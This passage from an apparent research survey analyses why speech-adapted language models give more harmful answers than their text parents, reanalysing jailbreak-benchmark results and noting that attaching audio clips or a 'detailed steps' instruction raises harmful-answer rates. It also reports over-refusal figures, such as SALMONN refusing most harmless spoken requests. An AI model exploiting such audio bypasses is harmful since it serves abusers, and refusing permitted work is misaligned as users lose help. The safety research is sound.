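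None of the three training stages was aimed at safety. The last one taught the model to answer more as it had with LoRA turned down, and so more like Vicuna. This might have restored some refusals along with the storytelling, but the stage used only twelve stories, which could teach the model to decline requests only indirectly.

SALMONN's parent model, Vicuna, is unusually easy to test because setting the LoRA scaling factor to zero restores Vicuna's original weights. Researchers can send the model the same typed requests with LoRA on and off, keeping the software and chat template fixed. Any difference in refusals then comes from LoRA. The connector stays in place when LoRA is off, so researchers can also run this comparison with spoken requests to separate LoRA's effect from that of the audio input.

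### Other models that started from base weights

SpeechGPT, from Fudan University, started from the base model LLaMA 13B. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe three training stages in *SpeechGPT*. They first added speech tokens to the vocabulary and trained the model to predict them on 60,000 hours of unlabelled audiobooks. They then trained it on 9 million pairs of speech and transcript, together with a text dataset from the MOSS chatbot project. Finally, they used LoRA to train it on 37,969 conversations from that text dataset, with the requests and answers also converted to speech tokens.

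One of their published examples is a spoken question about how to cheat one's parents. SpeechGPT answered that this was not a good idea. LLaMA had no chat tuning, and all the conversations in the recipe came from MOSS, so that dataset probably taught or strengthened the response. Speech adaptation can add refusals as well as remove them, if it includes ordinary chat data. (There is also some doubt about which SpeechGPT people test. Zhang and colleagues describe a 13-billion-parameter model, while Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *GLM-4-Voice*, list SpeechGPT at 7 billion.)

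GLM-4-Voice is a spoken chatbot from the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. It started from GLM-4-9B-Base, but only the paragraph on training settings in its paper specifies the base version; the abstract gives the parent as GLM-4-9B. Zeng and colleagues continued pretraining on 1 trillion tokens, 30 percent of them text, and then fine-tuned the model on spoken dialogues. They adapted most of the dialogues from text data, leaving out code and mathematics and shortening long answers. They describe filtering the data for quality but mention no safety examples or preference training.

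Spirit LM had no chat tuning. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens, split equally among text, speech, and passages that switch between the two. They state that it can generate harmful content, as pretrained base models can, and that anyone building an application on it should first add safety instruction tuning, citing Llama 2's chat models as an example. Because Spirit LM is still a base model, its harmful-answer rate is likely to depend heavily on the prompt.

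In *VITA*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2024) present VITA-1.0, which handles video and images as well as sound. They call Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 the base model and link to that checkpoint, which doesn't have "Instruct" in its name. Before adding any audio, they enlarged its vocabulary from 32,000 to 51,747 tokens to improve its Chinese and tuned it on 5 million synthetic text examples in Chinese and English.

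Audio training therefore started from Fu and colleagues' own instruction-tuned Mixtral, which they built from the public base model rather than from Mistral's official instruction-tuned version. If the 5 million examples included refusals, this starting checkpoint may decline far more requests than the base model does, but Fu and colleagues do not describe the examples in enough detail to tell. They also instruct the model in the system prompt to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", which could encourage refusals even without any training for them.

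### Models that started from instruction-tuned weights

LLaMA-Omni has the clearest documentation of any model here. In *LLaMA-Omni*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2024) name and link to its starting checkpoint, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the connector and the whole backbone to answer 200,000 spoken instructions in text, then froze both and trained a separate component to produce speech. The instructions came from two general datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat. The team prompted Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rewrite them to sound like speech and to write new, very short answers.

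This model could have lost refusals during speech training. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 seldom gave unsafe answers in the text test described earlier, but Fang and colleagues then updated every weight in the backbone during speech training. They describe no stage to protect or restore its refusals. Llama-3-70B-Instruct may have declined a few of the 200,000 instructions, in which case the training data would include its refusals, but it had little reason to decline everyday requests.

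Freeze-Omni also started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) never changed the backbone. They first trained an audio encoder on 110,000 hours of transcribed speech. They then took 60,000 multi-turn conversations from a MOSS dataset and replaced the original answers with new ones from the frozen backbone. In the last input-side step, they converted the questions to speech and trained only a short sequence of vectors, placed before each question, that prompts the backbone to answer it.

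Because the backbone writes the answers, the training targets match its existing behaviour. If one of the questions was harmful and Qwen2-7B-Instruct refused it in text, the refusal became the target for the spoken version, which helps carry refusals over to speech. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 plain spoken requests. Freeze-Omni gave no harmful answers and LLaMA-Omni gave them to 66 percent of the requests, so an instruction-tuned parent does not guarantee a low rate of harmful answers.

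To build DiVA, Held and colleagues froze Llama 3 and trained the audio side on 3,500 hours of people reading sentences aloud, with no instruction data. They ran Llama 3 on each recording's transcript and trained the audio side to make the recording produce the same internal state just before the first token of the answer. If the states match, so do the probabilities for that token. So if Llama 3 would begin its answer to a typed request with "I", as in "I can't help with that", DiVA should do the same when the request is spoken. But read-aloud sentences include few harmful requests, so this match has to carry over to requests unlike those in training.

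Held and colleagues call the backbone "Llama 3", without "Instruct", but it is much more likely to be the instruction-tuned version than the base model. They chose the model for its ability to follow instructions, and they present their method as a way to transfer helpful and harmless behaviour that text models already have. A base model would have had much less of that behaviour to transfer.

### The lineages side by side

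In the table, "none described" means that the developers reported no such stage in their account of training. They may have done safety work without reporting it.

| Speech model | Parent checkpoint | Parent's safety training | What the developers trained | Later safety or preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | LLaMA 13B | None; base model | Backbone, then LoRA | None described |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B, version not given | Second-hand refusals | Connector and LoRA | None described |
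| Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen-7B, pretrained | None documented; some instruction data in pretraining | Encoder, then backbone | None described |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B, probably pretrained | Depends on the version | Not stated | DPO; topics not stated |
| Spirit LM | Llama 2 7B | None; base model | Backbone | None; developers advise adding it |
| GLM-4-Voice | GLM-4-9B-Base | Base model; none described | Backbone | None described |
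| VITA-1.0 | Developers' own tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B | Undocumented | Encoder and connector, then multimodal instruction tuning | None described |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned; family refuses reliably in text | Connector and backbone, then speech output | None described |
| DiVA | Llama 3, probably Instruct | Instruction-tuned, if so | Audio side only | None described |
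| Freeze-Omni | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned; extent of safety training unclear | Audio input and speech output only | None described |

The type of starting checkpoint is more closely related to the amount of speech training than to the year. In 2024, developers built Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice on base models, and LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni on instruction-tuned ones. Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice each went through at least 100 billion tokens of further pretraining on text and speech. This would probably undo a chat model's tuning, so there is little reason to start from one. LLaMA-Omni's developers had only 200,000 spoken instructions and needed a backbone that could already hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues froze Freeze-Omni's backbone because they expected fine-tuning on limited speech data to damage its existing abilities.

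This pattern may not hold for newer models. The table stops at 2024 and leaves out VITA-1.5, Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and the open releases of 2026, so it is unclear whether developers now usually start from base or instruction-tuned weights. A recent release date is not enough evidence that a model's parent had safety training.

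## Inherited weakness and adaptation loss: definitions and the comparison that separates them

An audio-language model's high harmful-answer rate can come from inherited weakness, adaptation loss, or both. Inherited weakness is the tendency to answer harmful requests that was already present in the parent checkpoint, the text model from which the audio-language model was adapted. Adaptation loss is the increase in harmful answers, relative to the parent, caused by speech adaptation. Measuring that increase requires comparing the adapted model with its parent, but studies often use a different text model, so their results can mix the two explanations.

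### Splitting a reported drop in safety

Let $h(M,x)$ be model $M$'s harmful-answer rate for input $x$, where $x$ is $t$ for written requests and $s$ for the same requests spoken. Call the speech model $A$, its parent $P$ and the comparison model that a study chose $C$. If the study speaks its requests to $A$ and types them to $C$, the drop in safety it reports is $h(A,s)-h(C,t)$. Adding and subtracting $h(P,t)$ and $h(A,t)$ leaves this figure unchanged, and regrouping gives

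$$h(A,s)-h(C,t)=\underbrace{[h(P,t)-h(C,t)]}_{\text{choice of baseline}}+\underbrace{[h(A,t)-h(P,t)]}_{\text{change through adaptation}}+\underbrace{[h(A,s)-h(A,t)]}_{\text{speech-input gap}}.$$

*Choice of baseline* refers to how much weaker the parent already was than the comparison model. The *change through adaptation* is how much the training raised or lowered the model's harmful-answer rate on written requests. An increase is an *adaptation loss*. The *speech-input gap* is the difference between a model's harmful-answer rates when the same requests are spoken and when they are written.

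Suppose a speech model gives harmful answers to 65 percent of spoken requests, and a well-aligned chat model gives them to 20 percent of written ones. A study that compares the two would report a 45-point loss of safety. Suppose also that the speech model's parent gave harmful answers to 60 percent of written requests, and the speech model gives them to 35 percent. The 45 points then consist of 40 from the choice of baseline (60 − 20), −25 from adaptation (35 − 60), and 30 from the speech-input gap (65 − 35). Speech adaptation reduced harmful answers to written requests, but a reader who saw only the 45-point difference could conclude that it made the model much less safe. This could happen if the parent was a base model and the speech training data included chat data with some refusals.

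The parent in the example answers 60 percent of harmful requests regardless of which model it is compared with, so the difference due to the choice of baseline does not measure inherited weakness. If the study had chosen a comparison model that also answered 60 percent, that difference would be zero, but the parent would be just as weak.

A total close to zero can also mislead, because a gain and a loss may cancel out. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) reports that models such as DiVA and LLaMA-Omni behave much the same with audio as their text-only counterparts do with text, and concludes that adding audio did not compromise the safety of the underlying language models. To support that conclusion, each text-only counterpart must be the audio model's parent, and the change through adaptation and the speech-input gap must be reported separately.

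The equation is only arithmetic, so it holds for any four numbers. Its terms measure what their names suggest only if the researchers use the same questions, judge, number of attempts and chat format throughout.

In *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had already separated the last two terms for model performance in general. They gave written questions to a text model, then gave the same questions to the speech model in writing and aloud. They call the difference between the two models on written questions "catastrophic forgetting" and the speech model's difference between written and spoken questions "modality inequivalence". The distinction matters for LLaMA-Omni. Its parent had a safety score of 96.5 percent, while LLaMA-Omni scored 98.5 percent with text input and 11.4 percent with speech. The 87-point gap between text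 and speech input is slightly larger than the total drop of 85 points from the parent, because the score in text rose.

But the method works only if the text model is the one the speech model started from. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2-Audio with Qwen-7B-Chat, which scored 99.8 percent in text against Qwen2-Audio's 96.7. Qwen2-Audio probably started from the pretrained Qwen-7B instead. If so, the three-point gap includes both the difference between Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen-7B and the effect of adaptation, which may even have raised the score.

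### What the speech-input gap includes

If the developers froze the backbone, the change through adaptation is zero by construction, and any remaining difference from the parent is a speech-input gap. Whether to call that gap a loss is debatable. The parent never took sound as input, so it had no spoken refusals to lose, but a user who speaks a harmful request still gets an answer that the parent would have refused to give in text. Keeping the gap as a separate term avoids having to decide.

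Researchers can get a spoken baseline for the parent by giving it a speech recogniser's transcripts of the recordings. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) did this with the recogniser Whisper and two Qwen2.5 text models, which scored 97.3 and 98.3 percent for safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Transcription therefore reduced their refusals little or not at all, so hard-to-hear audio can't explain why a speech model does much worse on the same recordings.

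The gap also depends on how long the speech model is trained. In the same experiments, a speech model built on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 77.5 percent on spoken requests and 96.7 percent on written ones after 2,000 training steps, and 98.5 and 99.0 percent after 10,000 steps. The gap shrank from 19 points to less than one with the same backbone, so comparing two speech models is weak evidence about their backbones if one was trained for far fewer steps.

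### One speech recipe, two backbones

Splitting up the figures for existing models can show whether harmful answers rose after adaptation, but not whether the rise depended on the parent's safety training, because these models differ in too many other ways. The decisive experiment would apply the same speech-training recipe to two backbones, a base model and a safety-trained version made from the same pretrained weights. Each would also have a text-only counterpart trained on the same instructions in writing.

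The official instruction-tuned release is a poor choice for the safety-trained backbone because developers usually do not disclose its training data. *Refuse without Refusal* faced this problem with text models and used base models for its main analysis so the researchers could control the later training. Researchers running the speech experiment would instruction-tune both backbones on the same harmless data and add safety examples to one. Comparing the backbone without safety examples to a third, untouched base model would show the effect of instruction tuning alone.

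Researchers need the twins because further fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken refusals. Without a twin, they might blame sound for a loss that any new training would have caused. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) used such a control in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They fine-tuned finished speech models on either recordings or their transcripts, keeping the model, samples, LoRA settings and number of steps the same. The two-backbone experiment would apply this control earlier, when a text model is first turned into a speech model.

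Some speech tasks have no good written equivalent. The text version of "transcribe this recording" is to copy out a sentence, which probably changes the backbone less than learning to transcribe does. The twin is therefore a close match for training on spoken instructions but only a rough one for the long transcription stage that often comes first.

Here are invented harmful-answer rates for written requests, in percent:

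| Backbone | Before training | After speech recipe | Text-only twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| Base | 55 | 65 | 60 |

Speech adaptation raised the rate by 45 points on the safety-trained backbone and by 10 on the base model. Judging by the twin, 35 of the 45 points would have come from training on the same instructions in text, and the other 10 from the use of speech. Averaged over both backbones, the rate rises by 27.5 points, from 30 to 57.5 percent. This average fits neither model and understates the loss on the safety-trained backbone by 17.5 points.

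The average also depends on which models a researcher includes. With eight speech models like the second and two like the first, the average rise is only 17 points. A survey made up mostly of models with base parents could therefore report a modest effect of speech adaptation even if adaptation removed nearly half of the refusals in models whose parents refused often.

Part of the difference arises because the rate of answering harmful requests can't exceed 100 percent. A model that already answers 55 percent of them can rise by at most 45 points, while a model that answers 5 percent can rise by 95. Dividing each rise by the room available gives 47 percent for the safety-trained backbone and 22 percent for the base model. Adaptation still did more damage to the safety-trained backbone, which had more safety to lose, but the gap is smaller than in the raw rises of 45 and 10 points.

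No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this experiment on speech models with refusals as the outcome. The closest is *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of giving a speech model built on Qwen2.5-7B the ability to follow instructions. The Merge and Direct versions answered 56.3 and 53.0 percent of a set of general questions correctly, compared with 57.3 percent for the instruction-tuned text model. A similar comparison with harmful requests would be inexpensive by the field's standards. Question answering is no substitute for it, because refusals and other abilities can change in different directions. In text, for example, LLaMA-Omni's safety score rose slightly while its overall score fell from 81.4 to 74.3.

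Vision models offer a partial version of this comparison. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, applied the same image-training recipe to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna 7B v1.5. The rate of harmful answers to written requests rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent for Llama and from 11.6 to 58.7 percent for Vicuna. Vicuna had learned its refusals second-hand, and it lost them about as easily as Llama lost its deliberately trained ones. But the two backbones started at almost the same rate, so the comparison can't show how image training affects a model that starts with few refusals. It also lacks matching models fine-tuned only on text, so it can't separate the effect of images from that of further fine-tuning.

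### Objections to dividing the blame

A base model's harmful-answer rate in chat form may be an artefact of the prompt, since a base model is not a chatbot. *Base LLMs refuse too* gives some evidence for this. Given Gemma's official chat template, the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers had to change the labels. The Qwen base model had no such problem with its own template.

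Giving each model the format that suits it best also makes it harder to isolate the effect of training. *Efficient Speech Translation through Model Compression and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned releases of Qwen2-Audio, each with its recommended prompt. On English-to-German translation, the base release scored 6.15 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the instruction-tuned release scored 22.96. The difference could come from the training, the prompt or both, and a refusal test that used two prompt formats would have the same problem.

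Researchers can instead test the parent in several formats and use the full range of results in the equation. If the parent in the earlier example answers 40 to 60 percent of requests depending on format, the choice of baseline accounts for 20 to 40 points and adaptation for −5 to −25. The size of the adaptation effect is uncertain, but adaptation lowered the answer rate in every case.

Differences between base models tested in the same way are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. *Safety Pretraining* compared two models immediately after pretraining and found harmful-answer rates of 44 percent for the standard one and 11 percent for the one with safety data. A benchmark in completion form, such as the JB-Completions set that *Beyond Safe Data* used for its base models, suits a model that continues text, although continuing a harmful passage is not quite the same as answering a harmful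 request. The best option is to compare the speech model with its text-only twin, which learned the chat format from the same instructions, so the base model doesn't have to be put in chat form.

A harder objection is that the shares of blame given to the backbone and to speech adaptation depend on which change is counted first. In the table's invented figures, the safety-trained text model answers 5 percent of harmful requests, and a speech model built on the base model answers 65 percent. If the backbone is changed first and speech adaptation is added second, the backbone accounts for 50 points of the difference and adaptation for 10. In the reverse order, adaptation accounts for 45 points and the backbone for 15. The backbone's share of the 60-point difference is therefore 83 percent in one order and 25 percent in the other.

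Both calculations are correct. They differ because speech adaptation damages one backbone much more than the other, so the backbone has no single effect. Averaging the two orders would attribute 32.5 points to the backbone and 27.5 to adaptation, but this only splits evenly the points that the two calculations assign differently. Reporting the actual contrasts is more useful. The 45-point loss matters to a developer with a safety-trained backbone, and the remaining 15-point difference matters to one choosing between the two backbones for a speech model.

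The order matters for the speech-input gap as well. Suppose the parent in the first example, with a speech recogniser in front of it, answers 62 percent of spoken requests. The speech model adapted from it answers 65 percent, so adaptation raised the answer rate by 3 points for spoken requests even though it lowered the rate by 25 points for written ones. A claim that adaptation made a model safer or less safe is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of input.

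A later safety stage can hide both causes. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their vision models on safety examples after the image training, and the harmful-answer rates for written requests fell to 0.7 percent for the Llama version and 1.0 percent for the Vicuna version. The Llama version's rate had risen by 44.0 points during image training before falling by 53.7, so a comparison of only the parent and the finished model would show a 9.7-point improvement and miss the rise.

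Telling whether a safety stage restored refusals or supplied them for the first time requires a checkpoint from before that stage. This is a practical problem for Qwen2-Audio, whose final preference training may have included refusals. Side effects sometimes give a clue. The repaired Llama model refused 73.2 percent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 19.6 percent before the repair. But the original Llama chat model refused 68.0 percent of them, so a high rate of needless refusals does not prove that a model was repaired.

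### When a model misunderstands the request

All of these comparisons treat a low harmful-answer rate as a sign of safety. A speech model can also have a low rate because it did not understand what the user said. If misunderstood requests never get a harmful answer, then

$$h = u\,a\,q,$$

where $u$ is the share of requests the model understands, $a$ is the share of those it does not refuse, and $q$ is the share of those answers that are harmful.

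Suppose a text model understands every request, refuses 20 percent of them, and gives harmful content in 90 percent of its answers. Its harmful-answer rate is $1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A speech model built on it understands 70 percent of the same requests when they are spoken, refuses 10 percent of those, and gives harmful content in 80 percent of its answers. Its rate is $0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.50$. The speech model looks 22 points safer although it refuses half as often. Both models give harmful answers to 72 percent of the requests they understand, so the whole difference comes from comprehension. If further training improved the speech model's comprehension, its harmful-answer rate would rise even if it still refused 10 percent of the requests it understood.

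SALMONN's low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that Vicuna's refusals survived speech adaptation, because a model that declines most harmless requests will also decline many harmful ones without recognising the harm. *Audio Jailbreak* describes SALMONN's safety constraints as extremely strict but adds that the model often fails to help with harmless requests. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), SALMONN carried out only 27.6 percent of harmless spoken requests in a single language, refused 61.8 percent and deflected the rest. Another speech model, Voxtral, carried out 96.0 percent.

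The same thing happens in text when a model struggles with a language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model "refused" all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but a judge rated 96.2 percent of those refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4 percent of harmless prompts, and it often did not engage with the prompt.

Misunderstanding can raise or lower a model's safety score, depending on what researchers count. An irrelevant reply to a harmful request is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal, so it makes the model look safer on harmful-answer rate and less safe on refusal rate. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports the shares of non-refusals and unsafe answers separately, for both written and spoken requests. A large difference between the two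 shares means that many replies were neither refusals nor harmful, and reading some of them can help show whether the model understood the question. The same check would help with the LLaMA-Omni figures from Wang and colleagues, because a low safety score in speech doesn't necessarily mean that every remaining answer was harmful.

Aloufi and colleagues deal with the problem by scoring safety only on requests that the model understood. They sort the replies into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with a warning, and plainly harmful answers, and count the last two as unsafe. Qwen2-Audio refused an average of 46 percent of the spoken requests it understood and gave unsafe answers to 11 percent. About four-fifths of its non-refusals were therefore harmless, which can't be seen from the refusal rate alone.

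Scoring only understood requests can introduce a new bias, because each model may understand a different set. If a speech model mishears long, technical requests and its parent refuses those most reliably, excluding them from only the speech model's score distorts the comparison. The fairest comparison uses only the requests that both models understood and reports how many were excluded. Testing the speech model on harmless requests of similar length and vocabulary, played in the same voice, would show how much of its apparent caution is poor comprehension.

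## The study that reported a 45-point safety drop, and its baselines

Researchers often cite *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that speech adaptation makes text models less safe. The study tested four downloadable speech models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on harmful questions, both typed and spoken. It reported that two of the models, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, showed an average safety drop of 45.15 points compared with their text backbone. The comparison used Qwen-7B-Chat as that backbone, but Qwen-Audio-Chat was built from the same base model as Qwen-7B-Chat, not from Qwen-7B-Chat itself. The same is probably true for Qwen2-Audio.

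### The questions, the prompts and the judge

The questions, such as how someone could manufacture illegal drugs, came from FigStep, a benchmark made for vision models. Yang and colleagues left out its legal, medical and financial advice categories and kept seven others: illegal activities, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. Each category has 50 questions, for a total of 350. Google's text-to-speech system produced the spoken versions.

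The team put every question to each model five times and ran the whole experiment three times, so each model gave 5,250 answers per prompt setting. They set the temperature to 1.0, so each model sampled words according to its own probabilities and could answer the same question differently each time. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe text, judged the answers. In earlier work, the team had compared it with human judges and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.747, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The team warns that the classifier's false alarms may have made the rates slightly too high.

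The study used three prompt settings. In the plain-text setting, the model received only the typed question. In the prompted-text setting, the typed question came between the words "The audio content is" and "Please generate detailed steps for the question in the audio", although there was no audio. In the spoken setting, the model received a recording of the question along with the same written request for detailed steps.

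Yang and colleagues tested the text models in the two typed settings. They list Qwen-7B-Chat as the backbone of both Qwen speech models, Vicuna 7B v1.5 as the backbone of SALMONN-7B, and Vicuna 13B v1.1 as the backbone of SALMONN-13B. The table gives the percentage of questions that got at least one harmful answer in five attempts, followed in parentheses by the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

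| Model | Plain text | Prompted text | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 8.10 (2.17) | 21.81 (7.09) | – |
| Qwen-Audio | 19.71 (7.47) | 44.00 (19.49) | 77.24 (56.65) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 20.95 (6.59) | 28.48 (10.93) | 56.67 (28.11) |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 68.19 (39.96) | 80.86 (61.68) | – |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.76 (24.00) | 63.90 (50.46) | 67.33 (52.06) |
| Vicuna 13B v1.1 | 48.76 (21.26) | 76.38 (61.77) | – |
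| SALMONN-13B | 45.43 (38.86) | 70.29 (62.57) | 75.33 (68.76) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.38 (0.11) | 1.81 (0.44) |

Gemini had no text baseline. Yang and colleagues suggest that it did well because it has a separate safety filter and because Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start, though they could not verify how it was trained.

### Where the 45.15 points come from

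The 45-point figure comes from the per-question rates. Qwen-Audio gave a harmful answer to 77.24 percent of the spoken questions and Qwen2-Audio to 56.67 percent, an average of 66.96 percent. Subtracting Qwen-7B-Chat's rate of 21.81 percent on prompted text leaves 45.15 points.

The drop is calculated by comparing results on speech with results on text. Yang and colleagues describe it as a drop "on the text version of same questions", which sounds as if the speech models' results in this comparison also came from typed questions. The speech models did read typed questions in the prompted-text setting, and those results can be used to split the drop into two parts.

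| Points, per question | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat to speech model, both on typed questions | 22.19 | 6.67 | 14.43 |
| Typed to spoken questions, same speech model | 33.24 | 28.19 | 30.72 |
| Total | 55.43 | 34.86 | 45.15 |

About a third of the drop is therefore a difference between models on text input. The other two thirds is the gap between the speech models' safety on text input and their lower safety on speech input.

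Other reasonable ways of counting the drop or choosing the baseline would have given quite different figures. Counted per attempt, the drop is 35.3 points, of which 8.1 is the difference on text and 27.2 is the speech-input gap. Counted per question against Qwen-7B-Chat's rate on plain text, it is 58.9 points. Prompted text is a fairer baseline than plain text because the spoken questions came with nearly the same written instruction.

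### Did speech training dilute the refusals?

From the typed results, Yang and colleagues conclude that the backbone's safety alignment "is diluted during the multimodal training". They describe the text models as the backbones before that training. The conclusion doesn't follow for Qwen-Audio, because Chu and colleagues started it from pretrained Qwen-7B, which had not been trained on the safety examples used for Qwen-7B-Chat. Finding out whether speech adaptation weakened Qwen-Audio's refusals would require asking pretrained Qwen-7B the same questions, and Yang and colleagues did not test that model.

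Let $p$ be the percentage of prompted questions that pretrained Qwen-7B would have answered harmfully. The gap of 22.19 points on text then splits into

$$22.19=\underbrace{(p-21.81)}_{\text{choice of baseline}}+\underbrace{(44.00-p)}_{\text{change through adaptation}}.$$

If $p$ is 30, adaptation raised the rate by 14 points, a real loss of safety. If $p$ is 60, adaptation lowered the rate by 16 points, and the gap exists only because the comparison model was much safer than the parent. Adaptation made no difference if $p$ is 44 percent of questions, or 19.49 percent of attempts.

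Several of the base models discussed earlier gave harmful answers to a third or more of harmful requests, which suggests that the parent, pretrained Qwen-7B, was above that point. Those tests used other questions, prompts and judges, so they are only a rough guide. Qwen-7B may also have been more cautious than most base models because its pretraining included instruction data. But for "diluted" to be right about Qwen-Audio, pretrained Qwen-7B would have had to be unusually cautious for a 2023 base model. On plain text it would have had to be even more cautious, because Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers in only 7.47 percent of attempts.

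It is unclear whether Yang and colleagues used the right baseline for Qwen2-Audio, because Chu and colleagues do not specify which version of Qwen-7B they built it on. If it was the chat version, the baseline is right, and the rate on prompted text rose by 6.67 points per question, or 3.84 per attempt. That would be a real but small adaptation loss. With 350 questions, 6.67 points is only about twice the standard error, treating the two rates as independent. The increase is also a net figure, because the developers finished with preference training, which may have restored some refusals. Most of the apparent loss on text thus comes from Qwen-Audio, for which the baseline is wrong.

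The team also looked inside the models for signs of lost alignment. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful question, such as one asking how to prevent the manufacture of illegal drugs. The researchers took each model's internal state just before it began to answer and plotted the states with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other on a flat map. In Qwen-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions formed distinct groups, but the spoken ones overlapped. In Qwen2-Audio, the spoken questions stayed somewhat separate, with a narrower boundary than the typed ones.

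Yang and colleagues take the overlap in Qwen-Audio as a sign that sound disrupts the alignment the model has in text. That is a reasonable reading of the speech-input gap, but it doesn't show that the parent model, Qwen-7B, was safety-trained. Base models of other families can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts internally before refusal training, so pretrained Qwen-7B could have separated them too.

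Running pretrained Qwen-7B on the 350 typed questions, with the same judge, would supply the missing baseline.

### The gap between typed and spoken questions

The other 30.7 points are the difference between the typed and spoken results of the same weights, so replacing Qwen-7B-Chat with the true parent as the baseline would not change them.

Qwen-7B-Chat is also a defensible baseline for some purposes. It was the chat version of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model, so its rate shows what users of the text product got. A developer who replaced it with Qwen-Audio-Chat to add a voice feature would have had an assistant that answered harmful questions far more often. The whole drop matters to that developer, whatever caused it, even though it is a poor measure of what speech training did to the backbone.

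It is less clear how much of the 30.7 points comes from speech itself, because every spoken question came with a written request for detailed steps. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also report results for Qwen2-Audio when it was given the recordings with no text. Together with the main results, this gives four per-question rates for the same model.

| Qwen2-Audio, percent of questions | No added instruction | Asked for detailed steps |
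|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 20.95 | 28.48 |
| Spoken question | 25.43 | 56.67 |

Without the written instruction, speaking the question instead of typing it added only 4.5 points. With it, speaking added 28.2. Most of Qwen2-Audio's speech-input gap therefore appears only when a harmful recording comes with a harmless-looking written instruction. (The typed version of the prompt also had the extra words about audio content, so the instructions in the two rows differ slightly.)

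One possible reason is that Qwen2-Audio has two modes. In what Chu and colleagues call voice chat, the user just talks to the model. In audio analysis, the user can give it a recording with written instructions. Developers trained both modes together, but if the training data contained refusals mainly in conversations, the model may be less likely to refuse a request that looks like an analysis task. Nobody has tested this explanation on Qwen2-Audio. Another possibility is that the words "detailed steps" do more to make the model comply when the harmful words are in the audio.

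The per-attempt rate for the recordings alone is uncertain. The original study reports 10.06 percent. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, attributes a figure of 6.17 percent to the original study without explaining the change. The plain-text rate is 6.59 percent, so speech adds 3.5 points if the 10.06 percent figure is correct and nothing if the 6.17 percent figure is.

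Qwen-Audio cannot take a recording without accompanying text, so the researchers could not run this check on it. In another experiment, however, they typed the plain harmful questions and attached clips of silence or random noise, 2 to 14 seconds long. This changed Qwen-Audio's per-question rate by as much as 32.58 points. The change must have been a rise, because the rate without audio was only 19.71 percent. It is almost as large as the model's 33.24-point gap between typed and spoken questions.

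Qwen-Audio answers harmful questions more often when the prompt includes audio, even if the questions are typed. Any audio may make the prompt resemble the speech-training data, which paired recordings with questions and probably contained few refusals. Typed questions without audio look more like the text conversations that developers mixed into the same training. If so, much of Qwen-Audio's gap comes from which kind of training example the prompt resembles, and only part of it comes from difficulty recognising harm in speech.

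The gap between spoken and typed requests also differs across models and tests. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* reports that Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 1.54 percent of 520 AdvBench requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice and 2.31 percent when they were typed. That test used different requests from the original study, always took the model's most likely next word instead of sampling randomly, and had a written prompt that only told the model to respond to the speech. In the follow-up by Yang and colleagues, which used the original questions and judge, the newer Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers in 10.0 percent of spoken attempts and 13.09 percent of typed ones.

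### SALMONN against Vicuna

The SALMONN results come with a better baseline. SALMONN did start from Vicuna, and v1.1 is a plausible version for the larger model.

Yang and colleagues say the Vicuna models have very high rates of harmful answers because they are not safety-aligned. On prompted text, Vicuna 7B gave at least one harmful answer to 80.86 percent of the questions and Vicuna 13B to 76.38 percent. The SALMONN models had lower rates on spoken questions, at 67.33 percent for SALMONN-7B and 75.33 percent for SALMONN-13B. The subtraction that gave a 45-point safety drop for the Qwen models therefore gives a 13.5-point improvement for SALMONN-7B and a 1.1-point improvement for SALMONN-13B.

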